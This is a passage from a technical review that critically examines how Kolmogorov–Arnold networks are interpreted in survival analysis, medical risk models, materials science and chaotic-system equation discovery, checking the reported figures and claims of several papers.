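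The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order. By this measure, CoxKAN's formulas beat the standard model on four of five clinical datasets, with the largest gain from 0.583 to 0.623. On simulated data with known hazards, CoxKAN recovered three of four formulas. Its fourth formula was wrong but had the same C-index as the true one, 0.690.

In data on seriously ill hospital patients, the network combined age with cancer status. Knottenbelt and colleagues report in their results that the risk for patients with non-metastatic cancer falls with age until about 60 and then rises, but in their discussion they attribute this dip to patients with metastatic cancer.

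In a 2024 preprint of the study, Knottenbelt, Gao and colleagues checked which reading fits the data by fitting separate Cox models to subgroups of patients. For non-metastatic cancer, the slope was −0.004 per year up to age 60 and 0.003 after that, while for metastatic cancer it was 0.008. The dip therefore comes from the non-metastatic group, but it is small, because a slope of −0.004 lowers the hazard by only 8% over 20 years. They also chose the cut at 60 from the curve and tested it on the same dataset, so new patients might not show the dip.

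Knottenbelt and colleagues made a similar mistake with Wilms' tumour, a kidney cancer in children. In the subgroup check, the risk of relapse rose with age when the tumour cells looked favourable under the microscope and fell with age when they did not. They state the reverse in the text of both versions.

For brain tumours, the preprint and the published version give opposite accounts of how two genes affect the outlook. The preprint reports that the curves mostly agree with earlier findings that loss of PTEN and extra copies of EGFR worsen the outlook. The published version reports that extra copies of PTEN raise the hazard and extra copies of EGFR lower it, and it also cites earlier studies of both genes. The C-index for this dataset is the same in both versions, so the model probably did not change.

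In the preprint's formula, the EGFR term is $-0.3\sin(9x+0.8)$, where $x$ is the gene's copy number in standard deviations. This curve switches between rising and falling every 0.35 standard deviations, which suggests how a reader could find either direction for EGFR. With 320 features and only 400 training patients, the wiggles could easily be noise. Knottenbelt and colleagues acknowledge that CoxKAN's performance tended to vary with the random start of training.

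### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Even a correctly read curve can be misleading about causes. In the preprint's formula for one breast cancer dataset, METABRIC, chemotherapy adds 0.65 to $\theta$, which nearly doubles the hazard. This is probably because doctors tend to give chemotherapy to patients with more dangerous cancers. The severity of the disease is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the treatment and the outcome. The model cannot adjust for it properly because its nine features do not include tumour size or stage.

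The best-known medical example of a misleading curve is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a study of additive models for pneumonia and hospital readmission. The example goes back to a mid-1990s project that Caruana (2017) recounts in the talk *Transparent ML*. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. A rule-learning program produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk.

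The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma often sought care sooner, and doctors considered them very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Neural networks were the project's most accurate method, but the team chose logistic regression for safety because a network could have learned the same rule without anyone noticing.

A made-up example shows how treatment can reverse the apparent effect of asthma. Suppose that with ordinary care, 16% of pneumonia patients with asthma die, compared with 10% of the others, and that intensive care halves both figures. If 90% of patients with asthma and 10% of the others get intensive care, the overall death rates are 8.8% for patients with asthma and 9.5% for the others. Asthma now looks protective, although it raises the risk by 60% at either level of care. If doctors used the model to send patients with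 asthma home, the death rate in that group could rise to 16%.

The curve for asthma would be correct as a response claim and as an association claim, but wrong as a mechanism claim. Testing on held-out patients would not reveal the error, because those patients received the same kind of care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) lists heart disease and a history of chest pain as other conditions that seemed to lower the risk. Caruana considers the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer needs to predict what happens under existing care, while a doctor needs to know what would happen if the care changed.

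An additive model makes such a repair easier. In the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana explains that users can recognize a surprising pattern in the model and remove it. But in the example above, flattening the asthma curve would still understate the danger, because the true effect is a 60% increase. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, since related features might take over part of its apparent benefit. For a better estimate, researchers would need treatment data so they could compare patients with and without asthma who received the same care.

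### Curves that look familiar

The asthma rule attracted attention because it looked wrong. Confounding can also produce a curve that looks right, which gives nobody an obvious reason to investigate. In the preprint's formula for another breast cancer dataset, hormonal therapy lowers the hazard by 39%. Knottenbelt and colleagues list this result, which agrees with what doctors expect, among their key insights. They do not discuss the opposite result in the METABRIC formula, where hormonal therapy raises the hazard by about 7%. The way patients were selected for treatment could have influenced both numbers.

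They also interpret curves generously when there is no medical knowledge to check them against. They treat agreement with the literature as rediscovery, and they call for further research on two genes with no known role in the progression of brain tumours. For lung cancer, they describe the links with two genes as "novel, sensible associations", although the model's C-index was only 0.553. No curve can fail the check if familiar curves count as confirmation and unfamiliar ones count as discoveries.

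Specialists could make the check stricter by writing down their expectations before they see any curves. For each feature, they would state the direction, the approximate size of the effect and any point where it should level off, or say they have no expectation. Researchers could then count the matches. If each of ten curves had an even chance of going in the expected direction, at least eight would match 5.5% of the time and at least nine 1.1%. A single correct direction, such as the effect of stroke on heart disease, is weak evidence because it would occur half the time by chance.

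In the tumour study, a pathologist would probably have predicted that the malignancy score rises with all three plotted features. The drop for mean concave points would then have been one failed prediction out of three, giving the researchers a reason to look for its cause.

A blind test would help to check the specialists' judgement. Researchers could show them a real curve among three decoys, such as its mirror image or a curve from a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, and ask them to pick the real one. If the specialists did no better than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time, their approval of the real curve would be weak evidence for it.

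Neither method can correct an error that the specialists share with the data. Doctors whose experience comes from patients selected for hormonal therapy in the same way would expect the same curve. To correct both the curve and the doctors' expectations, researchers would need data in which treatment did not depend on the patient's condition, ideally from a randomized trial.

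## Thermoelectrics and soft materials: smoothness and built-in physical constraints

Asking specialists whether a curve looks right takes time, and the answer depends on the specialist. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Thermoelectric Materials Design with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Fronzi, Stampfl and colleagues (2025) instead argue that because splines have continuous values and slopes, a KAN avoids sudden jumps in its predictions, "ensuring physically plausible interpolation between sparse data points". If they were right, every spline KAN would be physically plausible, whatever curves it had learned.

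### What the errors show

Thermoelectric materials turn heat into electricity. Fronzi and colleagues predicted their Seebeck coefficient, which is the voltage a material produces per degree of temperature difference, and their band gap, which is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. The target values come from quantum-mechanical simulations of 15,000 crystals, a fifth of which were kept for testing. They compared a KAN of shape [128, 16, 1] with a multilayer perceptron whose nodes apply the ReLU function, $\max(0,x)$. The KAN had about twice as many parameters and took about eight hours to train, while the perceptron took minutes.

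| Test result, perceptron / KAN | Band gap (eV) | Seebeck coefficient (µV/K) |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.956 / 0.968 | 0.895 / 0.851 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0225 / 0.0324 | 5,474 / 7,085 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.150 / 0.146 | 73.6 / 69.3 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.087 / 0.094 | 38.5 / 39.1 |

The KAN's figures are inconsistent. The third row should be the square root of the second, but the square root of 0.0324 is 0.180, not 0.146, and the square root of 7,085 is 84.2, not 69.3. On a shared test set, the model with the higher $R^2$ must also have the lower mean squared error, but this is not the case for the band gap. The perceptron has slightly lower mean absolute errors for both properties. The table supports the claim that the two models are about equally accurate, but not a firm ranking of them.

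Fronzi and colleagues also cite the hardest materials as evidence for the KAN. They list nine compounds for each of two properties, and the KAN was closer than the perceptron to the true value for all 18. They describe these compounds first as the top 0.2% of errors and elsewhere as the largest disagreements between the models. If the compounds were chosen for the perceptron's largest errors, that choice alone would almost guarantee that the KAN looked better.

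They report that the KAN also did better on the 10% of compounds where the models disagreed most. This selection is fairer because it favours neither model in advance. But the perceptron has the lower average error overall, so it must have done better on the remaining compounds.

### Continuous, smooth and wrong

The perceptron is also continuous, because it only multiplies, adds and applies $\max(0,x)$, and none of these steps can produce a jump. Its slope can change suddenly, but a perceptron that uses SiLU functions instead has no such corners and is smoother than a cubic spline, whose third derivative jumps at the grid points.

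Fronzi and colleagues describe discontinuities in the perceptron's predictions, but these can therefore only be steep slopes, and splines can be steep too. A cubic spline whose coefficients step from 0 to 1 reaches a slope of 7.5 when its grid points are 0.1 apart, and 75 when they are 0.01 apart.

A smooth curve can also predict physically impossible values. Suppose four materials, evenly spaced along some feature, have band gaps of 3, 0.1, 0.1 and 3 eV. A parabola passes through all four points, but halfway between the middle two it predicts −0.26 eV, and a band gap cannot be negative. Straight lines between the points have sharp corners, but they predict 0.1 eV at the same place, which is possible. The true relation may also have a corner, because a band gap that shrinks to zero stays at zero once the material is a metal.

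The KAN did worse than the perceptron on the study's one check against a physical trend. Fronzi and colleagues expect materials with larger band gaps to have larger Seebeck coefficients. The rank correlation between the two was 0.11 in the perceptron's predictions and −0.02 in the KAN's. Fronzi and colleagues acknowledge that the splines may smooth out physically meaningful patterns. Both correlations are weak, though, and the proper benchmark is the correlation in the simulated data.

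The curves cannot settle the question, because their inputs have no known physical meaning. The 128 features come from Crystalformer, a separate neural network that turns a crystal structure into a list of numbers. The features that mattered most, $x_{39}$, $x_{68}$ and $x_{83}$, are identified only by their positions in that list. Fronzi and colleagues say that their maps of feature pairs recover expected behaviour, such as a higher Seebeck coefficient when a smaller band gap coincides with more charge carriers, although neither axis of these maps measures a band gap or a number of carriers.

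Another problem with the formula behind the maps is that it adds up all 16 first-layer curves of a feature to get the input of one node, although only one of those curves leads to that node. The network never computes this sum, as was also the case with the summed curves for the early-universe signal.

### Thin data, noise and the edge of the grid

Each bump of a cubic spline covers four grid intervals, so a wide gap in the data can leave some coefficients untrained. Suppose the true curve equals 2 everywhere, the grid points are 0.1 apart, all coefficients start at zero, and there are no data between 0.4 and 0.9. Two bumps lie entirely inside this gap, so their coefficients stay at zero. At 0.65 these two bumps carry 96% of the spline's weight. Without the SiLU term, the curve would fall smoothly from 2 to 0.08 and rise again, although nothing in the data caused the dip. With grid points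 0.25 apart, no bump would fit inside the gap, and the data on either side would determine the curve.

A finer grid also follows noise more closely. If the researcher fits one spline by least squares to $n$ points with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise shifts the curve at those points by a typical amount of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{G+k}{n}}$$

where $G$ is the number of grid intervals and $k$ the degree. For 200 points, cubic pieces and $\sigma=0.1$, the shift is 0.02 with 5 intervals and 0.05 with 50. With 197 intervals there are as many coefficients as points, so the curve can pass through every noisy value. The thermoelectric KAN had 30,960 spline coefficients for 12,000 training crystals. Its $R^2$ was nearly the same in training and testing, so it did not overfit badly on average, but an average says little about sparse regions.

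Beyond the grid, the bumps fade out and only the SiLU term remains. For example, an edge might learn the line $2x$ on a grid of five intervals from −1 to 1, with a SiLU weight of 0.4. In the standard software, the last bumps extend three intervals beyond the grid, to $x=2.2$. The edge returns 2 at $x=1$ but only 0.79 at $x=2.2$, so the curve turns downwards just outside the data. At $x=3$ it returns 1.14 instead of 6, and at $x=-3$ it returns −0.06 instead of −6.

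This can happen inside a network even when all the inputs are ordinary. Deschatre and Warin (2026), in *Input Convex Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, point out that one layer's output may fall outside the next layer's grid. Liu and colleagues proposed adapting the grids during training, but Deschatre and Warin report that this fails in practice. In their own design, each layer also passes on the range of values it can produce, and the next layer places its grid over that range.

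In *Can KAN CANs?*, Thakolkaran, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested an unconstrained KAN on noisy data from simulated soft materials. They stretched a simulated rubber-like plate with a hole, added noise to the measured displacements, and then smoothed them, as experimenters usually do. For three known material laws, they trained a standard KAN of shape [3, 2, 1] to recover the energy stored in the material.

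The model predicted energies and forces poorly. It also had negative stiffness, where the force falls as the material stretches further, and instabilities that the true material lacks. Its splines were of degree five, smoother than the usual cubic ones, but smoothness alone did not make the model physical. Thakolkaran and colleagues did not tune this network separately, so better settings might have helped.

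### Building mechanics into the network

A more reliable approach is to restrict the network so that it cannot break a known law. In *Constitutive Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks (CKANs)*, Abdolazizi, Aydin and colleagues (2025) do this for rubber, silicone and brain tissue. Their KAN predicts the strain energy $\Psi$, the energy stored in a deformed material, and they differentiate it to get the stress. The stored energy depends only on the current shape, so the model cannot predict that stretching a sample and letting it go creates energy.

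The inputs build in another law. If $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are the stretches in three perpendicular directions, one possible input is

$$I_1=\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\lambda_3^2$$

Rotating the sample does not change $I_1$, so it cannot change the predicted energy.

An undeformed material should have no energy and no stress. Abdolazizi and colleagues guarantee this with two corrections:

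$$\Psi=\Psi_{\mathrm{KAN}}-\Xi\,(J-1)-\Psi_{\mathrm{KAN}}^{\text{rest}}$$

Here $J$ is the volume divided by its value at rest, $\Psi_{\mathrm{KAN}}^{\text{rest}}$ is the network's energy at rest, and the software chooses $\Xi$ to cancel the stress at rest. For example, if the network has learned $J^2$, its energy at rest ($J=1$) is 1 and the slope of the energy is 2. The corrected energy is $J^2-2(J-1)-1=(J-1)^2$, which has zero value and zero slope at rest. The software recalculates the corrections throughout training.

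Researchers can also require the energy to rise with chosen inputs. The splines then continue beyond the grid as straight lines, with the slope they had at its edge, instead of reducing to the SiLU term.

Abdolazizi and colleagues tested the models on two rubber datasets and on measurements of human brain tissue and silicones of different hardness. They report that formulas fitted to the curves stayed accurate in all their examples. When fitting the formulas, they compared slopes as well as heights, because stress depends on the slope of the energy. They also gave up pruning, because it often removed nodes that barely changed the energy but strongly changed the stress.

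The shape of a learned curve still depends on the choice of input. The team also tried $\iota_1=\sqrt{I_1/3}$, which represents the average stretch of the molecular network in rubber. For the same material, an energy of $0.5(I_1-3)$ is a straight line when plotted against $I_1$ but a parabola, $1.5(\iota_1^2-1)$, when plotted against $\iota_1$.

### Convex by construction

Thakolkaran and colleagues add a stricter requirement to avoid the negative stiffness of the standard KAN. Every edge function must be non-decreasing and convex, meaning that its slope never falls. The slope of a spline with grid spacing $h$ is

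$$\psi'(x)=\frac1h\sum_i (c_{i+1}-c_i)\,\tilde B_i(x)$$

where the $\tilde B_i$ are bumps of one degree lower and are never negative. Two conditions on neighbouring coefficients are therefore enough:

$$c_{i+2}-c_{i+1}\;\ge\;c_{i+1}-c_i\;\ge\;0$$

The software meets these conditions by taking running totals twice, starting from non-negative numbers. Suppose training produces 0.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The software replaces the negative number with zero, so the running totals are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. These totals can never decrease, whatever numbers training produces. The software uses them as the steps between coefficients, which gives coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1.

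Sums and compositions of rising convex functions are also rising and convex, so the whole network has this property if every edge does. With suitable inputs, this gives polyconvexity, a standard mathematical condition for a stable material. The constraint also prevents the mirror-image flips that made slopes in ordinary KANs ambiguous, because a flipped curve would fall. Curves can still be stretched by a positive factor.

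Thakolkaran and colleagues trained ten networks for each of six simulated material laws and kept the one with the lowest training loss. The predicted stresses closely matched the true ones on six kinds of deformation outside the training data, though some predictions worsened at large strains. They also used two of the models trained on the noisier data to simulate a differently shaped plate. The $R^2$ for the local deformation was above 0.99 for one law and above 0.95 for the other.

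For the simplest law, symbolic fitting also recovered the right form. The true energy was $0.5K_1+1.5K_3$, where $K_1$ measures change in shape and $K_3=(J-1)^2$ measures change in volume. The fitted formula was $0.52K_1+1.50K_3$ with low noise and $0.54K_1+1.50K_3$ with high noise.

The Gent–Thomas law, an older model of rubber, shows how a formula can mislead even when the predictions are good. Its true energy is

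$$0.5K_1+\log(\tilde I_2/3)+1.5K_3$$

where $\tilde I_2$ is another measure of shape. With low noise, the fitted formula was

$$0.65K_1+0.03K_2+0.44K_3+1.58\log\!\left(35.2\,e^{0.69K_3}+1\right)$$

where $K_2$ is based on $\tilde I_2$. A reader might take the logarithm as a partial success, but it acts on the change of volume instead of on $\tilde I_2$. There it is almost a straight line. At $K_3=0$, the last two terms have a combined slope of $0.44+1.58\times0.69\times35.2/36.2=1.50$, which is the coefficient of the true volume term. The formula gets the volume term right and writes it in a confusing way.

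### What a constrained network cannot discover

Three of the six laws, including the Gent–Thomas law, are not polyconvex. Their trained models are polyconvex anyway, because the architecture forces them to be. We therefore learn nothing new about the material from finding that a constrained network is convex or has no stress at rest. Only features that the architecture does not fix, such as the size of a coefficient, can count as findings.

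Deschatre and Warin tested what happens when the convexity assumption is wrong by training a convex KAN on $1+2x-0.5x^2$, which bends downwards everywhere. Between −2 and 2, the convex function with the smallest average squared error is the straight line $0.33+2x$. Someone who saw this line without knowing about the constraint might conclude that $x$ has a linear effect. In a version with two inputs, where the function bends up along one and down along the other, the error was concentrated along the input where it bends down.

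The remedy is to compare the constrained network with an unconstrained one on held-out data. If the constrained network predicts as well, the constraint is at least compatible with the data, but if it does clearly worse, the constraint may be false.

The convexity constraint need not reduce accuracy when the target function is convex. In Deschatre and Warin's tests on a seven-variable function, the best convex KAN had half the average error of the best convex perceptron and less than a quarter of the parameters, but each training step took about 11 times as long.

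Researchers can also impose convexity on only some inputs. Deschatre and Warin describe such a network, and *Inelastic Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies the idea to materials that do not fully spring back. The curve for an unrestricted input can still bend in ways the researchers did not choose.

### Periodic trends without constraints

Zu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretation of Crystal Energy Landscapes with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, took the opposite approach. They gave their Element-Weighted KAN no physical constraints and report that it recovered trends of the periodic table. The network learns a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each chemical element. Its input is the average of the embeddings, weighted by each element's share $r_i$ of the atoms:

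$$f=\sum_i r_i e_i$$

For the iron oxide Fe₂O₃, this is $0.4\,e_{\mathrm{Fe}}+0.6\,e_{\mathrm{O}}$. A two-layer KAN turns the average into a prediction.

The main target was formation energy, the energy change per atom when a compound forms from its elements. The model is remarkably small, with about 8,100 parameters, and its mean absolute error on 75,993 simulated materials was 0.155 eV per atom. Zu and colleagues call this accuracy state of the art, but all 18 other models in their comparison have lower errors. The model cannot distinguish graphite from diamond, since both are pure carbon. It also predicts −0.39 eV per atom for all six entries for FeS₂, although their formation energies are between −0.18 and −0.64.

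Zu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, to interpret a version with seven numbers per element. The first component accounted for 32.7% of the variation. Its correlation was 0.686 with electronegativity, an atom's tendency to attract electrons, and −0.662 with atomic radius.

The network can be said to have learned this trend, because nobody supplied the periodic table. The trend is also too strong to be a coincidence. The researchers compared seven components with 27 elemental properties, which gives 189 correlations, but with 89 elements even the strongest of 189 chance correlations would rarely exceed 0.4. The trend also makes chemical sense, since differences in electronegativity help determine how strongly elements bind.

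However, a correlation of 0.686 means that electronegativity accounts for 47% of the variation in the first component and, through that component, only 15% of the variation in the embeddings. Radius fits almost equally well, so the analysis cannot show which of the two the network uses.

The result also concerns the embeddings, not the spline curves. An ordinary perceptron with the same kind of embeddings might learn the same trend, and training one would show whether the KAN contributed anything. Zu and colleagues do interpret the curves for another target, the band gap, where accuracy stopped improving after seven inputs. They suggest that the seven inputs correspond to electronic properties such as orbital contributions. But the plateau shows only that an eighth input did not help, not what the seven represent.

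The model's predictions don't determine even the first component. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 4 and 1. The first number is the main component, with 80% of the variation. If we multiply the second number by 4 and stretch its curves horizontally by the same factor, every prediction stays the same. But the variances are now 4 and 16, so the second number is the main component, again with 80%.

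A better test would be to predict electronegativity from all seven numbers at once by linear regression. Stretching or mixing the numbers does not change the regression's $R^2$, so researchers could compare $R^2$ across seeds and between a KAN and a perceptron.

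## Chaotic systems: different equations with the same behaviour

For a system that changes over time, researchers often want the law behind the data as well as good predictions. Such a law is a function $F$ that gives either the next state or the current rate of change:

$$x_{n+1}=F(x_n)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=F(x)$$

A researcher records a series of states, trains a KAN to reproduce $F$ and tries to read an equation from its curves. Chaos makes the result hard to check, because even an excellent model soon leaves the recorded path. In a chaotic system, a small gap $\delta$ between two states grows to about $\delta e^{\lambda n}$ after $n$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. The Ikeda map, a model of a light pulse in an optical cavity, has $\lambda=0.5025$, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1, a third of the range of $x$, in 14 steps.

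Researchers therefore compare long-run statistics. A chaotic system settles into a bounded region, its attractor, and a good model should trace the same attractor with the same Lyapunov exponents, one for each dimension. It should also visit each part of the attractor equally often. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this:

$$D=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of time the true system spends in cell $i$ of a grid laid over the attractor, and $q_i$ is the model's share. $D$ is zero when the shares match in every cell, and 0.02 when the system divides its time equally between two cells but the model divides it 60 to 40.

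### Two networks for one map

The usual way to find the equations is sparse regression. In the best-known version, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), the researcher lists candidate terms such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$, and the software looks for a weighted sum of a few of them that matches the data. The Ikeda map defeats this approach:

$$x_{n+1}=1+0.9\,(x_n\cos\varphi_n-y_n\sin\varphi_n),\qquad y_{n+1}=0.9\,(x_n\sin\varphi_n+y_n\cos\varphi_n)$$

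$$\varphi_n=0.4-\frac{6}{1+x_n^2+y_n^2}$$

Each line needs infinitely many terms when written as a sum of powers or waves. Panahi, Moradi and colleagues (2025) proposed KANs for such systems in *Data-driven model discovery with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*. Moradi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) describe two KANs for the Ikeda map in the preprint of the same title, the smaller one trained on 80% of 10,000 points. They also trained a one-layer KAN on a simulated food chain of a plant, a herbivore and a carnivore. To test a network, they fed each output back in as the next input and compared the resulting attractor with the true one.

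| System | KAN shape | True Lyapunov exponents | KAN's Lyapunov exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikeda map | [2, 4, 2] | 0.5025, −0.7263 | 0.5075, −0.7182 |
| Ikeda map | [2, 10, 2] | 0.5025, −0.7263 | 0.5033, −0.7311 |
| Food chain | [3, 3] | 0.0053, 0, −0.2288 | 0.0095, −0.000006, −0.3932 |

Both Ikeda networks match the true exponents to within about 1%, although one has 16 curves and the other 40. For the food chain, Moradi and colleagues also compared power spectra, the attractor's dimension and three divergences. They call the network's exponents consistent with the true ones, but the two nonzero exponents are 1.8 and 1.7 times the true values. They attribute the errors to how the exponents were calculated numerically. That is possible, since a wrong time unit would multiply both by the same factor, but these exponents do not support the model.

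The food-chain network cannot represent the true equations, whatever its Lyapunov exponents are. In the true equations, each herbivore eats plants at a rate proportional to $N/(N+0.16)$, where $N$ is the plant population. The rate is 0.44 at $N=0.2$ and 0.67 at $N=0.8$. A one-layer KAN adds a curve for plants to a curve for herbivores, so the effect of an extra herbivore cannot depend on the number of plants. The network can still produce a similar attractor because the data cover so little of the space of possible populations. By a standard formula, the true exponents give the attractor a dimension of about 2.02, so it is almost a sheet in three dimensions, and the sum of curves only has to be roughly right on that sheet.

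Moradi and colleagues conclude that many models, perhaps infinitely many, can generate the same attractor with the same statistics. They compare this to shadowing in computer simulations of chaos. Rounding errors push a simulated path away from the true path with the same starting point, but the simulated path can stay close to another true path with a slightly different starting point. Similarly, a learned function may behave like the true one without having its mathematical form. They add that a small error at each step does not guarantee realistic behaviour, because a model's path can still run off to infinity.

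The two Ikeda networks are modest evidence for a claim about so many models. Matching exponents do not show that the two functions differ, and the networks might use different curves to represent nearly the same function. The general claim is still correct, as a simpler example shows.

### Two population laws that no data on the attractor can separate

Suppose a population, as a fraction of some maximum, follows

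$$f(x)=3.8\,x(1-x)$$

from one year to the next. This map is chaotic. Its highest possible value is $f(0.5)=0.95$, and the lowest value it reaches from there is $f(0.95)=0.1805$. Once the population is between these limits, it never leaves them. Now take a second law:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}17.31\,x^2 & \text{if } x<0.18\\ 3.8\,x(1-x) & \text{if } x\ge 0.18\end{cases}$$

The two laws agree at every population size that occurs in the long run. They have the same attractor, and on it the same exponents and one-step predictions, so both would perfectly fit a century of records from it. But if a fire reduced the population to 0.05, it would recover to 0.18 the next year under $f$, while under $g$ it would fall to 0.043, then 0.032, then 0.018, and die out.

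Here the responses themselves differ, whereas with ambiguous curves inside one function, a reader could still compute the whole network's response and get a single answer. The data do not determine a KAN's values outside the visited region. Moradi and colleagues likewise note that their networks' dynamics may differ outside the relevant region.

Long-run statistics can fail to separate even laws that disagree on the attractor. One map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.8 becomes 0.6. Another doubles numbers below 0.5 and sends any larger $x$ to $2-2x$, so 0.8 becomes 0.4. Both spread their values evenly between 0 and 1, and both have a Lyapunov exponent of $\log 2$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is zero because it ignores the order of the values. A power spectrum would separate the maps, since successive values have a correlation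 of 0.5 in the first and zero in the second. One-step errors would separate them immediately. A model of a chaotic system therefore needs to pass tests of both long-run statistics and one-step errors, and these tests cover only its behaviour on the attractor.

### KANDy and the terms it receives

Three papers from 2026 try to get an explicit equation by restricting what the network can learn. *KANDy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) uses a one-layer KAN whose inputs include the state variables and ready-made terms such as $xy$. Each output is a sum of one curve per input, so if a curve is a straight line, its slope is a coefficient in the equation. Training penalizes errors in the rates of change and in short simulated paths.

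They argue that depth makes equations harder to discover. In support, they prove that a network with three squared sums cannot produce both $xy$ and $xz$, the two products in the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection. But this is a limit on narrow networks. A KAN can build each product from two squares, as in the earlier multiplication examples, so four squares are enough.

| System | True right-hand side | KANDy's equation |
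|---|---|---|
| Hénon map, $x_{n+1}$ | $1-1.4x^2+y$ | $1.0-1.4x^2+1.0y$ |
| Lorenz, $dy/dt$ | $28x-xz-y$ | $27.378x-0.972xz-0.7y+0.178$ |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, $u_t$ | $-uu_x-u_{xx}-u_{xxxx}$ | $-0.839uu_x-0.459u_{xx}-1.179u_{xxxx}-0.002$ |
| Inviscid Burgers, $u_t$ | $-uu_x$ | $-1.084uu_x-0.026$ |

The last two rows are partial differential equations for a wave $u$, and subscripts mark derivatives in time or space. The network recovers the Hénon map exactly, but this is an easy case because the map's equations are already sums of one-variable functions.

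For the Lorenz system, KANDy finds the right terms plus small constants, but its coefficient of $y$ in the equation for $\dot{y}$ is off by 30%. Slote and colleagues report that the simulated path still stayed close to the true one for five Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$ and $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. The sum of all three Lyapunov exponents would have shown the error. In this system, it equals the sum of the coefficients of $x$, $y$ and $z$ in the equations for $\dot{x}$, $\dot{y}$ and $\dot{z}$ respectively. The true sum is $-10-1-2.67=-13.67$, while the learned equations give $-8.86-0.70-2.70=-12.26$.

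For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic patterns in space and time, Slote and colleagues suggest that the coefficient of 0.459 instead of 1 may reflect a different scaling of space and time. This explanation doesn't count in the equation's favour, because freely rescaling space, time and $u$ can turn any three positive coefficients into 1. To check whether 0.459 is correct, one would need to know the scaling actually applied to the data.

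On the Burgers equation, which describes waves that steepen into shocks, ordinary least squares gave a main coefficient of −1.083, almost the same as KANDy's. It also kept four small false terms, while KANDy's only extra term was a small constant. The KAN therefore helped more by leaving out false terms than by improving the estimate of the main coefficient.

Slote and colleagues also present the Ikeda map as a success where sparse regression fails. The recovered coefficients are 0.9000, −0.9000 and 1.0001, against true values of 0.9, −0.9 and 1. However, the researchers computed the angle from its known formula and gave the network the four products of $x$ and $y$ with the angle's sine and cosine. Only the coefficients remained to be found, and ordinary regression could have found those. Clarkson University's announcement, *Clarkson Researchers Develop AI Tool That Finds the Equations Behind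 Complex Systems*, gives KANDy more credit than this experiment supports. Moradi and colleagues had a harder task, since their networks received only $x$ and $y$, but they did not get an equation.

Concurvity becomes a problem again when the list of terms is long. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the inputs included $u$, $u^2$ and $u^3$. In sparse regression each term has one coefficient, but in a KAN the curve for $u$ can be a parabola and cancel the curve for $u^2$. Slote and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may fit the data if the list is too rich.

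### Sparse regression on every edge

*SINDy-KANs* (Howard, Brunton and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network's depth and restricts the curves on its edges instead. While the KAN trains, the software fits each curve with a sparse sum of functions from a short library, such as $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The training objective rewards agreement between the resulting formula and the data, which moves the curves towards functions the library can express. Some nodes can multiply their inputs.

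Depth lets the method build terms that are not in the library. From 1,000 samples of $\cos(x^2+y)$, it returned $0.9999\cos(1.0000x^2+0.9999y)$, while the standard KAN software missed the $x^2$. Partway through training, the formula was the equivalent $\sin(x^2+y+\pi/2)$, and the sparsity penalty then favoured the shorter cosine form.

Howard and colleagues also recovered the equations of a damped pendulum, whose angular acceleration is $-9.81\sin x-0.05y$ at angle $x$ and angular velocity $y$. With two hidden layers, the learned formula was $-9.7975\sin x-0.0499y$. With one hidden layer it was

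$$-9.7877\sin x-0.0499y-0.0185x$$

For small swings, $\sin x$ is close to $x$, so the false term makes up for the sine's slightly low coefficient (9.7877 + 0.0185 = 9.8062). A physicist can reject the term without more data because angles of 0 and $2\pi$ are the same position, but the term gives them accelerations that differ by 0.12. The pendulum is not chaotic, so this test is easier than the Ikeda map in one respect, and the library already contained the sine.

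### Equations with higher derivatives

*Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Dynamics* (Slote and Fish, 2026) extends KANDy to laws for second and third derivatives. One layer estimates the derivatives from a short window of past measurements, and further layers express each higher derivative as a sum of curves. The free-form version needs no list of terms, but it can represent only laws in which each term depends on a single quantity.

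The damped sine-Gordon equation, a wave equation, meets this condition:

$$u_{tt}=u_{xx}-\sin u-0.2\,u_t$$

Slote and Fish recovered coefficients of 0.99, −1.00 and −0.20. They did not have to supply the sine as a term, because it appeared as the shape of the curve for $u$. The data ran from −1.8 to 11.6, just over two full periods, so they support the wave shape much better than a short, gently bent curve would.

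They also tested the chaotic Genesio–Tesi system, $x'''=-1.2x''-2.92x'-6x+x^2$. From measurements of $x$ alone, they recovered the coefficients to within roughly 8%, and the learned law reproduced the attractor. This is stronger evidence than the Ikeda result because the network had to learn the parabola on its own.

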